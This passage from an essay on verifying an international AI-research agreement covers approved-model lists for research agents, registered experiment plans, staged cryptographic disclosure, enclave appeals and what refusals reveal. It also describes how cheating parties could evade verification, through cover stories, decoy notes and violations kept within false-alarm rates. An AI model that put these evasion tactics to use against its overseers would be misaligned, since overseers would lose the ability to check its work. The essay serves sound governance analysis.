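The list allows versions A, B and C if the agents' model is on it and blocks all three if it isn't. Leaving the model off would also stop a lot of permitted work, because a model that can improve a training program can also write ordinary software. The list also doesn't affect human researchers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden task as the hardest violation to catch.

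The parties could also require approval for every newly trained model. They could then approve the filtered model in versions A and C, and refuse the stronger model in B and the filtered model's successor in C. This gives the right answer in all three versions, but only after the research is finished, when the company already has the method and could use it on unmonitored chips.

Under a ban on named methods, all three versions would be legal until the parties added the new method to the list and illegal afterwards, including the safety team's use of it. A public list would also show everyone else which methods work.

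Where improvements are hard to name, Scher proposes measurable substitutes. For training data, an agreement could limit the share of AI-generated text, the models that may generate it or the subjects it covers. A limit on AI-generated text would be easier to apply than a judgement about purpose, but it could restrict a hospital that trains a model on AI-generated patient records to protect real patients' privacy.

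### Registering the plan in advance

Registration addresses the question of purpose before the work begins. A company would file a plan, and later queries would check only whether the record matched it. For version A, the plan might allow 40 runs of up to 2 × 10^19 operations each and require a test for hazardous knowledge after every run. It might also name the safety team as the only recipient and forbid any other use of the method without a new plan. An ordinary program could check the number of runs and tests, and a model inspector could look for signs that another team had used the method.

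Version A passes. The authorities would refuse an honest plan for version B. If the company filed A's plan but carried out B's experiments, the record could match the filed plan until the general-model team received the method. In version C, the safety team keeps to its plan and the general-model team breaches the rule by using the method without registering, so nobody has to work out what either team intended.

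Scher thinks that registration could therefore reduce plausible deniability, because a violation would mean either that the authorities had misclassified a plan or that someone had evaded registration, which would be flagrant. But a team could follow an approved plan exactly and discover that the method saves far more computing power than anyone expected. Scher cautions that the effects of research are hard to predict, so some approvals would turn out badly even if reviewers were careful. A plan could include a stopping rule. For example, if a run reached its target score with less than half the usual data, the team would have to stop and report the result.

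Research also rarely goes exactly to plan. The agents might repeat three failed runs and finish with 43, or notice something odd and test it immediately. A strict comparison with the plan would flag both, but a loose one could let a cheating team add experiments. The parties could allow quick amendments to the plan. Scher expects an automated system could be much faster than existing American reviews of clinical trials and other research on people.

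The plan would also reveal the research idea before the company had any results. A model inspector could review the plan in an enclave, though it might misjudge a plan just as it might misjudge a finished record. A mistake would do less harm at this stage, because an innocent company would face a delay and could revise its plan without having been accused of anything.

| Rule | Effect on A, B and C | Permitted work it blocks | Prohibited work it misses |
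|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 10^21 operations a month | All three go ahead | Safety experiments on larger models | Methods that small experiments can reveal |
| Agents may use only approved models | All three go ahead or all three stop | Programming and science that need a more capable model | Work by people, and misuse of approved models |
| Ban on named methods | All three are legal until the method is listed | Safety work that uses a listed method | Methods that nobody has listed |
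| Registered plans | A passes; B and C fail if the general-model team's use comes to light | Unplanned follow-up experiments | False plans that the team appears to follow, and effects that nobody predicted |

### Five steps of disclosure

Even a mismatch with a registered plan needs an explanation, and someone has to judge whether the explanation is true. The system overview leaves open what its procedure of increasing disclosure would involve. The parties could use a ladder like this one, moving to the next step only if a doubt remained:

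| Step | Who learns what | Doubt it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Automated verdict | The verifier learns one word | Whether the agreed program judged the committed record |
| Cited reasons | Both sides learn which files led to the flag and what kind of evidence they contain | Whether the flag came from one stray phrase or a pattern across many files |
| Selected excerpts | The verifier reads a few sentences or fields | Whether the files say what the inspector reported |
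| Cleared human inspectors on site | A few people read the surrounding files, question staff and probably learn the method | Whether the wider context changes the meaning |
| Neutral panel | Its members see the disputed evidence, and other governments receive reasons with the secrets removed | Whether the accuser's own experts were biased |

For the second step, the system overview suggests releasing only the hashes of the suspicious data. The inspected party would then know which files to explain and couldn't substitute others.

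The third step requires a record that the company can open in parts. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes one for North Korea's nuclear sites. The United States wanted a complete list, but could use it to choose targets if talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would draw up the whole list at the start and publish only a single hash of it. The list would have an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map grid, including the empty ones. North Korea could later open one entry and prove that it came from the original list, without revealing anything about the others.

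Each entry would also have an outer layer describing the type of site and an inner layer holding details such as the number of warheads. North Korea could reveal the inner layer shortly before an inspection. If the United States suspected a missing site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared a site there. If it hadn't, a special inspection would follow. This would give North Korea a reason to make the list complete from the start.

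An AI company could keep one entry for every hour of every declared chip, including idle hours. For 10,000 chips over a year, the record would have about 88 million entries, and the company could use 27 hashes to prove that any one of them belonged to it. Each entry's outer layer might name the team and its registered plan, the next might contain instructions and notes, and the innermost might contain the code. In version C, the outer layers could show that the general-model team had trained a model without a suitable plan, though the verifier might need the code to confirm that the team had used the safety team's method.

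These layers would protect the method only if people and agents wrote about aims and methods separately. If a memo discussed both in one sentence, someone would have to redact part of the sentence, and the verifier might suspect that the redaction had changed its meaning.

The two sides would also have to agree on who chooses the entries. Philippe and colleagues say that random choices would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that each side choose entries from the other's records at agreed intervals and ask for particular fields, such as a warhead's location. For AI research, the verifier could ask who received a result without asking for the result itself.

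Human inspectors can follow up evidence that nobody thought to include in a query. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China place auditors inside selected organisations, including those whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. A company doing version A would be an obvious candidate. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater physical access can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready. However, under the draft agreement, the technical body shares everything it receives with both powers, so inspectors would have to leave documents on site and report only their findings.

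Scher and colleagues leave the final ruling to the agreement's Executive Council, a political body that can arrange closed technical sessions. The agreement would have to add a neutral panel. An accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Five days may be enough to explain one file, but a panel would probably need longer to judge the purpose of a whole programme.

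### Appeals inside the sealed environment

An innocent company might be able to clear itself before any person reads its record. The enclave prototype in which both parties sign a complete plan beforehand includes an appeals procedure for this. The flagged party has a limited time to submit one of two kinds of evidence:

- **A small correction to the data.** If a typing error caused the flag, the party corrects it and the enclave repeats the check.
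- **A second question.** If the inspector mistook the name of an internal product for that of a public figure, the party can propose a question whose answer would expose the mistake.

The enclave evaluates both under instructions that the two sides have signed, so neither side can use an appeal to extract data or widen the inquiry. A public log records each appeal and its outcome, and adds a summary of a few words if the appeal succeeds. A party that kept altering its data to find a version that passed would leave a long list of rejected attempts there.

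This procedure assumes that exonerating evidence exists if and only if a flag is wrong. That is reasonable when the flag comes from a misread product name, but it often fails when the flag concerns purpose.

Sometimes nobody has recorded the fact that would clear the company. In version A, the company is innocent because nobody plans to use the method for a general-purpose model, and people rarely record that they have no such plan. The best evidence may not exist yet. If the company later trains a filtered model and never uses the method for anything else, its account becomes more credible, but that could take months.

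In other cases the fact itself is secret. Suppose a company developed the method for a military sensor that must learn from very few examples, a specific application the agreement permits. The file that would clear the company may be more sensitive than the file that caused the flag. An enclave could check the file without releasing it, but the company might not have permission to submit it, and the armed forces might not trust the enclave. Even the summary in the public log could reveal that the sensor exists.

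A guilty company may also have exonerating evidence, because it can prepare a cover story in advance. The parties could accept only files the company had committed to before the flag, which would stop it from inventing a memo afterwards. But a company that had disguised version B as version A from the start would have plenty of dated notes about hazardous knowledge. Corrections to the data are even riskier, because the company could remove the flag by "correcting" the one sentence that revealed its purpose. For purpose verdicts, the parties should probably limit corrections to obvious errors and have the enclave compare the old and new text.

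Appeals could still be useful. In the earlier example, an inspector flagged 9 prohibited projects and about 49 permitted ones. Suppose 80% of the permitted projects are cleared on appeal, along with 20% of the prohibited ones, whose developers give a false cover story. About 10 permitted and 7 prohibited projects would remain flagged, so the share of correct flags would rise from 15% to 42%.

Whether the inspector can flag projects more freely and rely on appeals to clear innocent parties depends on how well the appeals work. If the inspector caught 99% of prohibited projects but also flagged 20% of permitted ones, 198 innocent parties would have to appeal. If appeals succeeded at the same rates as before, only 17% of the remaining flags would be correct.

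### What a refusal shows

A party may refuse to move to the next stage of disclosure. A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt when innocent parties would often refuse in the same position. Suppose 90% of guilty companies and 30% of innocent ones would refuse to show an excerpt. A refusal then triples the odds of guilt, raising a flagged project's chance of being prohibited from 15% to 35%. At a military site where 80% of innocent parties would refuse, the same refusal raises the chance only to 17%.

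The verifier can learn more by offering alternatives, as inspectors do under managed access. An innocent party with a military secret might refuse to release a memo but let a cleared inspector read it, or offer other evidence of where the method went. A party that rejects every alternative, including those that would protect the secret, is more suspicious. Its refusal still isn't proof of prohibited research, since it may distrust the inspectors or believe that any inspection would leak the secret.

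If every refusal counted as a violation, the verifier could force disclosure by threatening a public finding, but if refusal had no consequences, every guilty party would refuse. The draft includes a consequence that doesn't require a finding of guilt. When its technical body can't get enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. An agreement could apply the same rule to a project whose owner refused to explain a flag. This would stop further experiments, but the owner would keep any method it had already found.

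Militaries would be unlikely to accept frequent shutdowns. Under the draft, sensitive sites could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might find this unfair. A cheating state could also move its prohibited research to such a site. In return for less inspection, a site could accept stricter technical limits, such as slow connections between chips. These allow finished models to run but make large-scale training difficult. Small experiments would still be possible, since each of the 40 runs would take only about 20 minutes on 16 H100s.

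### Using flags to obtain secrets

Staged disclosure also gives a dishonest verifier a reason to raise false alarms, because a single flag reveals little but the later steps could reveal the method. The verifier might propose a question that seems reasonable, such as whether a company's code contains an unlisted training method. The answer would be "yes" for many of the most innovative companies, and inspectors would then examine the research that a spy would most like to see. If an unresolved flag could also shut down chips, the verifier could use false alarms to slow a rival's permitted work.

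Under the draft, a request to inspect a suspected site needs credible information and the consensus of the Executive Council, and both the inspected and the requesting party must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit by consensus.

These limits would also protect a guilty state. If the accused state had a seat on the council, it could block an inspection by itself, whereas under the chemical convention three-quarters of the council must vote to stop one. The annual limit could be too low. If all 58 flagged projects in the example were in one country, the verifier could follow up only about a third of them. The 17 left after appeals would fit within the limit, but an average of nearly two prohibited projects would already have appealed successfully.

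The inspected party could exploit the limit by filling permitted projects with suspicious-looking notes, so that the verifier wastes its inspections on them. A reader commenting on the system overview described an easier tactic, in which a cheater keeps its violations within the usual rate of false alarms and waits for the verifier to stop taking flags seriously. The parties could reserve some inspections for projects picked by a joint random draw, including projects the model inspector has cleared. Decoys wouldn't divert those inspections, and the verifier couldn't steer them towards a secret it wanted.
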